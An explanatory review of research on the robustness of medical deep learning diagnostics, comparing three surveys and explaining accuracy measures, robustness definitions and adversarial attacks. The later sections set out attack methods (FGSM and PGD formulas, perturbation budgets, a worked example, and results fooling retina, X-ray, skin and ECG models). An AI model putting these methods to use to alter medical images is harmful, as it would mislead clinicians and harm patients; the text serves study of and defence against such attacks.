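# Robustness of deep learning diagnostics to attack and error: what the reviews conclude

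## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to be robust?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. A network of simple mathematical units, arranged in many layers, turns an input such as an image into an output such as a diagnosis. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the answers people have attached to the examples. Researchers and companies have built deep learning models that suggest diagnoses from X-rays, microscope slides, heart traces and patient records, and on some tasks these models match or beat specialists. But Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) point out in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* that developers seldom test them on new patients during ordinary clinical work.

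Robustness is how well a model's performance holds under a stated kind of change. The change may be a blurred image, a new scanner, a different group of patients, or a deliberate alteration.

### From the scanner to the report

*A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of a chest X-ray through a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. The X-ray machine sends the image to the hospital's central image store, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The PACS automatically forwards it to a commercial AI tool, which checks for fluid around the lungs, fractures and several other findings. The results come back about five minutes after the examination, and software writes them into a draft report. A radiologist confirms, corrects or rejects each finding and adds whatever the tool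 missed before the report goes to the doctor who asked for the X-ray.

Other hospitals leave out the radiologist's check. Some AI tools send their findings straight to the archive, and Jorg and colleagues warn that a doctor without radiology training may see a false finding there and act on it. At a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye, emergency physicians get the AI output directly in their image viewer, a median of four minutes after the X-ray.

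Even if the model itself is sound, a fault in the steps that prepare an image for it can also spoil the result. Software has to select the right image of the right patient, but the labels on image files are often incomplete or inconsistent, according to a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. More software then adapts the image to the model. For example, the system tested in Munich by Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* resizes every X-ray to 1,025 by 1,025 pixels and rescales its brightness to run from 0 to 1.

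The model outputs a number. The Mardin system gives each X-ray a score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings, and its manufacturer set the threshold so that only scores above 50 count as a finding. The score need not be a probability, so a score of 60 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of disease.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, checked the Mardin system against CT scans of the same 920 emergency patients. CT is much the more sensitive examination, so it served as the correct answer. For pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, the counts were these:

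| | CT shows pneumothorax | CT shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 59 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
| Model does not flag it | 6 (false negatives) | 853 (true negatives) |
| Total | 65 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 59 of 65, or 90.8%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 853 of 855, or 99.8%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 912 of 920, or 99.1%.

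Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to misread, because when a condition is rare, it mostly reflects the patients who don't have it. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 855 of the 920 patients, an accuracy of 92.9%, but would miss all 65 cases of pneumothorax. The emergency physician who read the same X-rays for the study, without any clinical information, had an accuracy of 94.0% and found 33 of the 65.

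A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. In the Mardin study, 59 of 61 flags were correct. But every patient in the study had been ill or injured enough to have a CT scan, and pneumothorax was fairly common among them. Suppose the same sensitivity and specificity held among 10,000 patients of whom only 50 had the condition. The model would correctly flag about 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 23 others, so about one flag in three would be false. Damar and Yaman warn against applying their predictive values to ordinary emergency patients.

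Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. When Rudolph and colleagues lowered it for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in hospital inpatients, sensitivity rose from 76.3% to 93.5% and specificity fell from 88.8% to 66.4%. The model would have raised an alert on 59.1% of inpatient X-rays instead of 40.6%. Extra alerts take up attention, and the follow-up tests cost money. With a tuberculosis tool in rural Nigeria, a threshold of 0.3 meant 738 laboratory tests, compared with 435 at 0.5, according to figures in *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening*.

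Statistics alone cannot determine where to set the decision threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should depend on the medical consequences of each error. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery whenever the estimate reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a patient with cancer.

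Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the threshold usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Damar and Yaman could not calculate an AUC because they had no access to scores of 50 or below.

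Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have a high AUC and still give misleading probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all the ovarian model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors relying on it would then advise even women at extreme risk against extensive surgery. The model would lose calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The real model has a milder form of this problem. Among 894 women recruited after its development, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

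### Robust in what, and to what?

To call a model robust, then, is to leave the sentence half finished. A philosophical account from 2023, which Balendran and colleagues cite as a general definition in causal terms, supplies the rest. It requires a robustness target, the thing that has to stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. It also requires a domain, meaning the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over a domain *D*, with tolerance *α*, if

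*d*(*T*, *T*ₘ) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*,

where *T*ₘ is the value of the target once someone has set the modifier to *m*, and *d* measures the distance between the two values. The definition is causal because it concerns what would happen to the target if someone intervened on the modifier, whether or not anyone ever does.

In the Munich data, whether the model counts as robust depends on the choice of target. With the developer's own threshold for pleural effusion, accuracy was 83.0% in inpatients and 86.0% in outpatients, so the model is robust if the target is accuracy, the modifier is patient group and the tolerance is five percentage points. But sensitivity was 76.3% in inpatients and only 46.8% in outpatients. That gap is far too wide for any reasonable tolerance, although its exact size is uncertain because the estimates rest on 200 X-rays from each group and one radiologist's reading.

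The words "for every" make the definition strict. If a hospital group owns four types of X-ray machine and the model's sensitivity falls sharply on one of them, the model is not robust over that domain, even if its average sensitivity is high. A claim of robustness over those four types also does not cover a fifth type bought next year. A developer cannot truthfully claim robustness to all data, because every model performs badly on some data.

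Robustness in this sense does not guarantee good performance either, so it is useful only in a model that already performs well. A model that never flags anyone would have the same sensitivity, zero, on every machine.

Writers on medical AI use "robust" much more loosely, and in different senses. Javed, El-Sappagh and Abuhmed (2024), in *Robustness in deep learning models for medical diagnostics*, tie robustness to usability, privacy, calibration and even the capacity to take in new medical guidelines. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US standards institute NIST, use the term for resistance to attacks on security and privacy, and set ordinary inaccuracy aside. Balendran and colleagues counted eight concepts of robustness in the healthcare literature, so two papers can both report a "robust" model without having any measurement in common.

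### Generalization and validation

Generalization, in the strict sense, is good performance on new cases from the same population as the training data. Robustness is stable performance when the population, the equipment or the input changes. In practice the two overlap, because researchers often test both by trying a model on patients from another hospital. Calibration is one aspect of performance, so it may or may not stay stable when the model moves there.

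Internal validation tests a model on cases that were not used to train it but come from the same population. External validation tests the finished model on data from institutions that contributed no training data. Van Calster and colleagues also count tests on data from a later period or a different care setting as external validation. Clinical validation provides evidence that the model is accurate and useful for its intended patients, users and workflow. A model can perform well in internal and external validation without being clinically validated. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not establish that a model can aid decisions, because neither measure accounts for how much harm each kind of error does.

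### Accident and intent

Most changes to a medical image come from how it was taken or stored. Patients move, detectors add noise, software compresses files, and hospitals use different radiation doses. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Researchers have made them from images of cancerous lesions, from heart traces, and from clinical notes, where they swapped a few words.

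A model can handle random errors well and still do badly under deliberate attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Such a rare failure hardly matters when the noise is random, but an attacker will look for it, using methods that search for the most damaging small change.

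Testers measure robustness to accidental and deliberate changes differently. For accidental changes, they can sample typical disturbances and average the results. For deliberate changes, they need the worst case within some limit, which they can usually only approximate. A good worst-case result is also some evidence of robustness to accidental changes, because random noise is unlikely to break a model that a capable attacker cannot break with changes of the same size. But it is not evidence that the model can handle a new scanner that changes the whole image by more than the limit allows.

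Ordinary cybersecurity protects accounts, networks and stored files. An intruder who deletes X-rays or rewrites a finished report can harm patients without fooling any model. An altered image can fool a model even on a perfectly secure server, because the attack exploits what the model has learned from its data and needs no flaw in the surrounding software. The two problems overlap in the image archive, because an attacker must gain access to it before altering a stored X-ray.

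### Three questions about an attacker

A claim that a model is robust to attack needs a description of what the attacker wants, knows, and can change. Security researchers call this description a threat model.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts an attacker's possible aims into harm to integrity, availability and confidentiality. An attack on the integrity of a chest X-ray model might make it miss one patient's tumour while otherwise working as before. An attack on availability would degrade the model until the hospital had to switch it off, and an attack on confidentiality might reveal whether a certain person's scan was in the training data.

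A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker does not and may see only its outputs. The attacker might be able to change the image under examination, the training images or their labels. A usable threat model specifies all of this. For example, the attacker might be someone who can edit files in the archive, has never seen the model's parameters, and wants one nodule to go unreported without a radiologist noticing any change to the image.

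Carlini and colleagues observe that a claim of robustness is hard to test or trivially false unless it sets limits on the attacker. An attacker with unlimited powers could replace the X-ray with a healthy person's, and no model could withstand that.

The limits also have to be realistic. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems. All six attacks they considered were possible somewhere, but academic papers often assumed an attacker who could alter more of the training data, or send the model more queries, than companies usually allow. The survey did not focus on hospitals. A hospital can learn little from an attack's published success rate until someone has checked who there, if anyone, has the access the attack requires.

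## What do the reviews cover, and how reliable are they?

Three reviews together cover most of the research on robustness in medical AI, but they address different questions. Balendran and colleagues asked what researchers mean by robustness in healthcare, and how the meaning varies with the kind of data and model. Javed and colleagues asked what makes deep learning diagnosis robust or fragile, which security and privacy attacks threaten it, and which software tools and measures can help. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers only deliberate attacks on models that analyse medical images and the defences against them.

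### How the reviewers found their studies

Balendran and colleagues posted a protocol online for their search and selection. On 1 March 2023 they searched three databases, using queries a librarian had helped write. They also checked the first 200 results on Google Scholar, the websites of relevant conferences, and the reference lists of the papers they included. The databases returned 8,585 records, which fell to 6,920 after duplicates were removed, and the team rejected 6,201 on title and abstract. Ten papers from the other sources brought the number for full reading to 729, of which 274 met the criteria.

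The result is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied. It does not pool their results or judge which methods work.

One person did most of the screening. Two reviewers independently screened a random 200 records, then one of them screened the rest, and a third person checked 15% of the rejected records. They screened the full texts the same way, with both reviewers reading 50 papers. One reviewer then drew up the eight concepts and refined them with a second. Another team could repeat the search but might well sort the papers differently, as Balendran and colleagues acknowledge.

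The search queries relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so they could have missed a paper that tested a model at a second hospital but used none of these words. The team also left out papers that only propose a new way of making adversarial examples, so their figures understate how much research there is on attacks.

Javed and colleagues searched Google Scholar and seven other services for papers published between January 2010 and August 2023, and followed up references. They found about 3,374 papers to screen, and in their table of earlier reviews they give their own coverage as 381. Their review is a narrative survey, which means they discuss the works they consider relevant. The selection criteria in their appendix conflict. They restrict the review to supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, but elsewhere say they included unsupervised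 and reinforcement learning. They also say they considered only studies focused on AI, computer science, mathematics, philosophy and psychology, yet they discuss many medical papers.

Dong and colleagues list nearly 60 studies of attacks and about 70 of defences, dating from 2018 to 2024. Neither their introduction nor their tables explain how they found these studies, so a reader cannot judge what they missed. They also ran their own tests of models trained to resist attack, an advantage over the other two reviews, which only describe other people's results. They did this because published tests of defences used such different settings that the results were hard to compare.

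### Eight concepts of robustness

Balendran and colleagues arrange their eight concepts by the stage of a model's life at which each problem arises. Four belong to the collection and preparation of data:

- **Input perturbations and alterations** are accidental changes to the input. Researchers have tested image models with random noise, blur, rotation, changes of brightness and JPEG compression, and models of gene activity with extreme values.
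- **Missing data** means that part of the input is unavailable. A patient's record may lack a few measurements, or a model that combines several kinds of data may have to do without one of them altogether.
- **Label noise** is error or uncertainty in the answers attached to the training examples. In one study of eye scans, the labels came from recorded treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Experts also disagree with each other, and software that extracts labels from written reports makes mistakes.
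- **Imbalanced data** contain far fewer examples of one outcome than of another. In a study of COVID-19 patients, for example, 11% died and 89% survived.

Two more kinds of robustness concern how the model is built. The first, feature selection and extraction, concerns the measurements the model uses. Researchers check, for example, whether the same genes emerge as important in different subsets of patients, or whether a measure of texture in an ultrasound image changes with the contrast setting. The second, model specification and learning, concerns the developer's choices, such as the settings of the training program. Results are robust in this sense if they hold up when those choices change, but this does not show that the model will work on a blurred scan.

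The last two concepts apply when people validate and use the finished model. The concept of external data and domain shift covers new populations, scanners and care settings, such as a move from planned admissions to emergencies. Adversarial attacks are deliberate alterations of the input.

### What researchers have tested

A single paper may cover several models or kinds of data, so Balendran and colleagues counted combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept. The 274 papers contained 526 of them. Input perturbations were the commonest concept, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the rarest, with 15 (3%). Researchers working with different data worried about different things:

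| Type of data | Combinations (share of 526) | Concepts that stood out (share within the data type) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 167 (31.7%) | Label noise (23%), adversarial attacks (22%) |
| "Omics": large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules | 105 (20.0%) | Feature selection and extraction (22%) |
| Measurements computed from images before training | 84 (16.0%) | Feature selection and extraction (33%) |
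| Clinical data | 82 (15.6%) | Missing data (20%) |
| Physiological signals, such as heart traces | 41 (7.8%) | Adversarial attacks (7%) |

The remaining 47 combinations involved mixed data or other sources, such as voice recordings.

Deep learning accounted for 269 combinations (51.1%) and was the only type of model for which researchers had examined all eight concepts. Other machine learning methods, such as decision trees, made up 134 (25.5%), and linear regression models 64 (12.2%). Hybrid models, which use deep learning to extract features and a simpler method to make the prediction, made up 15 (2.9%), covering four concepts. Label noise featured in 16% of the deep learning combinations and 13% of the hybrid ones, though the hybrid figure represents only two combinations. Input perturbations and domain shift were the leading concerns across all types of model.

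Adversarial attacks appeared in about 40 combinations, less than 8% of the total. All of these were deep learning combinations, and they made up 15% of that group. Nine in ten involved images, and only one study attacked clinical notes.

None of this shows that simpler models are safe. Balendran and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nature of the attack, in which the altered input has to look unchanged to a person. That requirement suits pictures and heart traces better than tables of numbers. But attacks on tables are possible too. Javed and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Kireev and colleagues for protecting models built from many decision trees, which use tabular data for tasks such as fraud detection and medical diagnosis.

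The counts also reflect which data are easy to get. Lung medicine, gynaecology and neurology supplied nearly half of the combinations, which Balendran and colleagues attribute to public datasets, one of which holds 108,948 chest X-rays. A threat may therefore be rare in the literature because nobody has published suitable data, even if it often harms patients. Similarly, the 27% for input perturbations reflects how much researchers studied them, not how often models fail on poor images.

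### Ten types, and where the lists conflict

Javed and colleagues divide robustness into ten types. Six of them concern changes in data, concepts or models:

- **Noise robustness** is the ability to handle errors and gaps in data.
- **Adversarial robustness** is resistance to deliberate manipulation.
- **Domain robustness** is steady performance across hospitals and patient groups.
- **Transfer robustness** is the ability to carry over what a model has learned about one disease or type of scan to another.
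- **Conceptual robustness** is the ability to cope with differences in medical terms and definitions.
- **Model robustness** is stability when the training data, the parameters or the inputs change.

The other four are broader qualities of a system. Interpretable robustness means giving explanations that people can understand, and scalable robustness means coping with large amounts of data. Ethical robustness covers fairness, privacy and patient autonomy. Resilient robustness is the ability to recover from breakdowns, data breaches and natural disasters.

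Balendran and colleagues list damaged inputs, missing data and wrong labels separately, whereas Javed and colleagues group all three as noise. Separating them is more useful because they have different remedies. A developer can ask experts to correct wrong training labels, but that will not help a model classify a grainy X-ray.

Some of the ten types also overlap so much that nobody could count the evidence for each separately. Javed and colleagues define model robustness to include both noise and attacks. They discuss a 2022 experiment on cancer images, by Joel and colleagues, under both adversarial robustness and model robustness. Ridge regularization, a standard technique that discourages large parameter values, appears under noise, interpretable and scalable robustness.

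Any claim of robustness needs a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes, but the broader qualities may not always have both. Interpretability can, since a model's explanation should stay much the same when the input changes slightly. Javed and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that measured this. Fairness can too, and Balendran and colleagues count tests across age groups, sexes and races as tests of domain shift. But much of what Javed and colleagues discuss under these headings is good practice rather than robustness. For example, a model may be unfair without lacking robustness if it is equally unfair in every hospital, on every scanner and in every year.

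Dong and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can access, and add two classes to the usual white-box and black-box attackers. Grey-box attackers have full access to the model for a limited time and use it to train a second network, which can then produce adversarial images without further access. No-box attackers cannot make even the limited number of queries allowed to black-box attackers, so they create images that fool a model of their own and rely on the same images fooling the target.

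Many writers use "black-box" for no-box attacks too, so two papers can report black-box success rates for attackers with very different levels of access. Dong and colleagues consider black-box and no-box attacks closest to real conditions. Yet about four in five of the attack studies in their table include a white-box attack, which assumes more access than they expect attackers to have in practice.

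### Which threats each review covers

| Threat | Balendran and colleagues | Javed and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage to inputs | Yes, the commonest concept | Yes, as noise | Only in connection with defences |
| Missing data | Yes | Within noise | No |
| Wrong or uncertain labels | Yes | Within noise | No |
| Imbalanced data | Yes | Within bias, outside the ten types | Only as a reason why medical models are vulnerable |
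| Domain shift | Yes | Yes, as domain and transfer robustness | No |
| Evasion attacks (altering the input to a finished model) | Yes, except papers that only design attacks | Yes | Yes, the main subject |
| Poisoning and backdoors (corrupting the training data) | No | Poisoning briefly; backdoors in a comparison of software | No |
| Privacy attacks | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions to a language model) | No | No | No |
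| Breakdowns and disasters | No | Yes, as resilient robustness | No |

The most systematic of the three reviews, by Balendran and colleagues, leaves out attacks on training data and attacks on privacy. They define an adversarial attack as an alteration of the input, which excludes corrupting the training data. The closest concept they cover is label noise, but they describe only its unintentional causes. An attacker who chose which labels to change could do more harm with the same number of errors. The privacy omission matters because a model that gives stable answers may still reveal whose records it was trained on.

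Javed and colleagues cover privacy, and their breadth is the main reason to consult them. Dong and colleagues cover evasion in the most depth, but they count only attacks on a finished model in use. Someone listing the threats to a hospital would need all three reviews, plus other sources for any detail on poisoning and for anything on prompt injection.

### Errors in formulas and references

The survey by Javed and colleagues contains mistakes that could mislead anyone who copies from it. One is a "compliance score", meant to show how far an organisation meets the regulations that apply to it. The printed formula is

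compliance score = (total number of standards ÷ number of standards met) × 100.

The fraction is upside down, so hospitals that meet fewer standards score higher. A hospital that met all 20 standards would score 100, while one that met only 10 would score 200. For a hospital that met none, the formula would divide by zero.

Another mistake concerns fairness. Under the name "predictive parity", the survey gives the condition

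P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *D* = *d*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *D* = *d*′),

where *Y* is the patient's true condition, *Ŷ* is the model's prediction, and *d* and *d*′ are two groups of patients. In words, among people who have the disease, the model flags the same share in both groups. That is equal sensitivity, and its usual name is equal opportunity. Predictive parity reverses the two events:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *D* = *d*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *D* = *d*′).

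Here the requirement is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct in both groups.

A model can satisfy the survey's formula exactly even though its flags are much less reliable in one group than in another. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, 1,000 people have the disease. The model correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 450 healthy people, so two in three flags are right. In the second group, only 100 people have the disease. The model correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 healthy people, so fewer than one in six flags is right. A doctor who trusted flags equally in both groups would be wrong about most of the people flagged in the second.

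The same formula appears a page later as "equalized odds". That is a stricter condition, because it also requires equal false-positive rates.

The references have problems too. To show what their survey adds, Javed and colleagues compare it with earlier work in a table that includes papers on supply chains, transport, wireless networks and smart cities. Few of these papers were meant to review medical diagnosis, so the comparison is weak evidence of a gap in the medical literature. The text and table are also inconsistent about which paper covers supply chains. The one named in the text is listed in the table as a survey of language processing.

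Several of the survey's citations do not fit the claims they are meant to support. For the analysis of health records, the survey cites a paper on finding faults in a rooftop heating and cooling unit. For predicting how patients respond to treatment, it cites one on thermal management systems, and for clinical decision support, one on plant diseases. All three titles contain the word "diagnosis", which suggests that a keyword search found them and nobody checked them closely enough.

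The survey also lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software twice. It describes the second entry as similar to the first but with extra features, although both cite the same 2018 paper.

Dong and colleagues are more careful, but not entirely consistent. They first write that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, generally preserves performance on ordinary images. Later they write that it can reduce accuracy on those images by an amount that would be unacceptable in many medical uses. A hospital considering this defence would need to know which is true of its own model.

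### How far to trust the conclusions

Javed and colleagues mainly conclude that the many published defences against adversarial and privacy attacks often fail when the attacks are more sophisticated. They recommend more varied training data, transfer learning and estimates of the model's uncertainty, and call for measures of robustness that go beyond accuracy.

The survey offers little support for the conclusion. It compares ten defences in a table that uses phrases such as "moderately effective", without figures or references. One of its clearer sets of before-and-after numbers comes from a detector of malicious software, whose accuracy fell from 98.9% to 67.5% under attack and recovered to 83.9% after retraining. This shows a weakness in that defence, but it is not evidence about diagnosis. Many of the limitations the survey attributes to individual studies are guesses about what "may"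 or "could" go wrong, such as that a defence might struggle with extremely subtle attacks. The conclusion could still be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments that attacked the defences.

The reviews also draw on some of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the experiments were separate. For example, the reviews by Balendran and colleagues and by Javed and colleagues both cite Joel and colleagues' study of cancer images as an example of adversarial attack.

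The reviews agree most convincingly that published results are hard to compare. Balendran and colleagues found eight meanings of "robustness", Dong and colleagues found that defences were tested under incompatible conditions, and Javed and colleagues found that the usual measures were inadequate. This conclusion does not depend on any single experiment or on the accuracy of a formula.

All of this work is dated. The two broader reviews stopped searching in March and August 2023, more than a year before they came out, so they barely cover foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. Balendran and colleagues ran a further search for such models in October 2024 and found only two eligible studies, both too recent for their review. Javed and colleagues discuss one evaluation of ChatGPT, which used a medical dataset alongside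 product reviews and general language tests, and devote a paragraph to suggestions for future research on large language models. Neither review is much help to a hospital in predicting how a diagnostic system built on a foundation model will behave.

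## How can a small change to an image alter the diagnosis?

The usual evasion attack on an image model changes nearly every pixel of the image by an amount too small to see, without altering the model. Each change alone has almost no effect on the output, but tens of thousands of them, all shifting the output in the same direction, can reverse the diagnosis.

The altered image still shows what it showed before, and a doctor would still read it the same way. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) uses this to distinguish adversarial attacks from other tampering, such as painting a tumour into a scan. It argues that adding small, bounded noise is more feasible because the result is sure to look realistic.

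### The loss and its gradient

Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax and the model gives a probability *p* that it is present. A common loss is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusts all the parameters to bring the loss down.

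An attacker can run the same calculation on the image, keeping the parameters fixed and working out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change, one for each pixel, make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker can make the model more wrong by slightly brightening pixels with a positive rate and darkening those with a negative rate.

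The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the direction of each rate and moves every pixel by the same amount:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *f*(*x*) the model's output and *y* the correct answer. *L* is the loss, ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. The perturbation budget *ε* is the largest change the test allows.

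An attacker's budget can limit the change to an image by L-infinity distance or L2 distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 4/255 lets every pixel change by up to four of the 255 steps between black and white. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across pixels. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 3.5. With that L2 budget, an attacker could instead turn twelve pixels from black to white, which the L-infinity budget would not allow.

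### A worked example

The simplest image model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, a greyscale image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. In this example, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001.

For a patient who has the disease, the gradient of the loss at each pixel is −(1 − *p*) times that pixel's weight. FGSM therefore darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, and every change lowers the score. With a budget of 4/255, the total fall is

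50,176 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.79,

provided no pixel is already too close to black or white to move that far. A score of 0.5, which means a probability of 0.62, drops to about −0.29, a probability of 0.43. If the threshold is 0.5, the model has changed its answer from diseased to healthy. A budget of about 2.5/255 would have been enough.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel out. When all the weights are equal in size, the score typically shifts by about 0.0035, less than 1/200 of the shift the attack causes.

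Dong and colleagues describe an influential explanation in which a deep network, though not a weighted sum, responds to small changes enough like one for the same arithmetic to apply. In another explanation they report, models learn patterns that help predict the right answer in the training data but that tiny changes can disturb.

### Repeating the step

In the weighted sum, the best direction for each pixel never changes, so one step is enough. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the image changes, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

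*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*))).

The step size *α* is smaller than the budget. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than *ε* from its original value back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that an attack on a melanoma model was more effective when it altered the skin image in repeated steps. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, FGSM, a single-step attack, cut the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 30.0%. PGD, which took 20 steps under the same limit, cut it to 0.4%.

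Both formulas require the model's parameters, so both are white-box attacks. They also use the correct answer *y*, which the attacker has to know or assume. Accuracy can fall far below chance because the attacker uses *y* to push each image away from the correct answer.

### The first experiments on medical images

The best-known warning to doctors is an article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. The experiments are in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), for which Finlayson, Chung and colleagues trained three models on public data to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. All three used ResNet-50, a widely available network already trained on everyday photographs.

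Their PGD attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.02, or about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried adversarial patches, which visibly cover part of the picture but work on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches taken from real images that the model had classified most confidently. The table gives the accuracy for each case.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
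|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, using the target model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, using a different model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, using the target model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, using a different model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with full access to the models, the models were wrong on every image, with an average confidence of 100%. A hospital could not have caught these errors by sending low-confidence cases to a radiologist.

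Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks and the same type of network but allowed smaller changes to the images. With a limit of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The chest X-ray model became easier to fool when it had more diseases to tell apart. With a limit of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four.

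Two details limit how far these figures apply to a hospital. The two-class chest X-ray model had an accuracy of 94.0% on unaltered images but an AUC of only 0.61, so it ranked patients with a pneumothorax above those without one only slightly more often than chance would. A successful attack on it is therefore weak evidence of how hard a good model would be to fool. Also, an attack limited to 0.3/255 changes each pixel by less than half a grey level. An ordinary eight-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the altered image in that format would remove the changes by rounding.

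In a 2022 study of cancer images, Joel and colleagues attacked models that classified lesions on CT, mammograms and MRI. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, report that when pixel changes were limited to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grey level, the models' accuracy was 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. Each model had its own data and task, so the lower figure for MRI does not mean that MRI scans are the most vulnerable.

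### Heart traces

The same formulas apply to an electrocardiogram (ECG), which is a list of voltages instead of a grid of pixels. But PGD moves neighbouring voltages up and down by fixed amounts, which leaves square steps in the trace that a heart doesn't produce. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) solved this by smoothing the changes, replacing each one with a weighted average of those around it. They built this smoothing into the search, so the program looked for changes that would still fool the model after smoothing.

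The attackers targeted a 13-layer network that had won a public competition to classify heart rhythms from a single pair of electrodes. They used 8,528 recordings, each lasting from nine seconds to about a minute, and kept a tenth for testing. The network was 88% accurate. The attackers had full access to it and changed its answer on 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. When the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, they tried to make the network answer "normal".

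Han and colleagues also tested whether doctors could see the changes, which most studies of this period did not. Two specialists looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs showed the same rhythm. In a second test, they tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smoothed version. Guessing would give 50%, so the smoothed changes were hard to see but not quite invisible.

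An attacker also does not need to hit one exact pattern of voltages. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered trace by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. Repeating this with the other altered traces produced misclassified versions of 87.6% of them.

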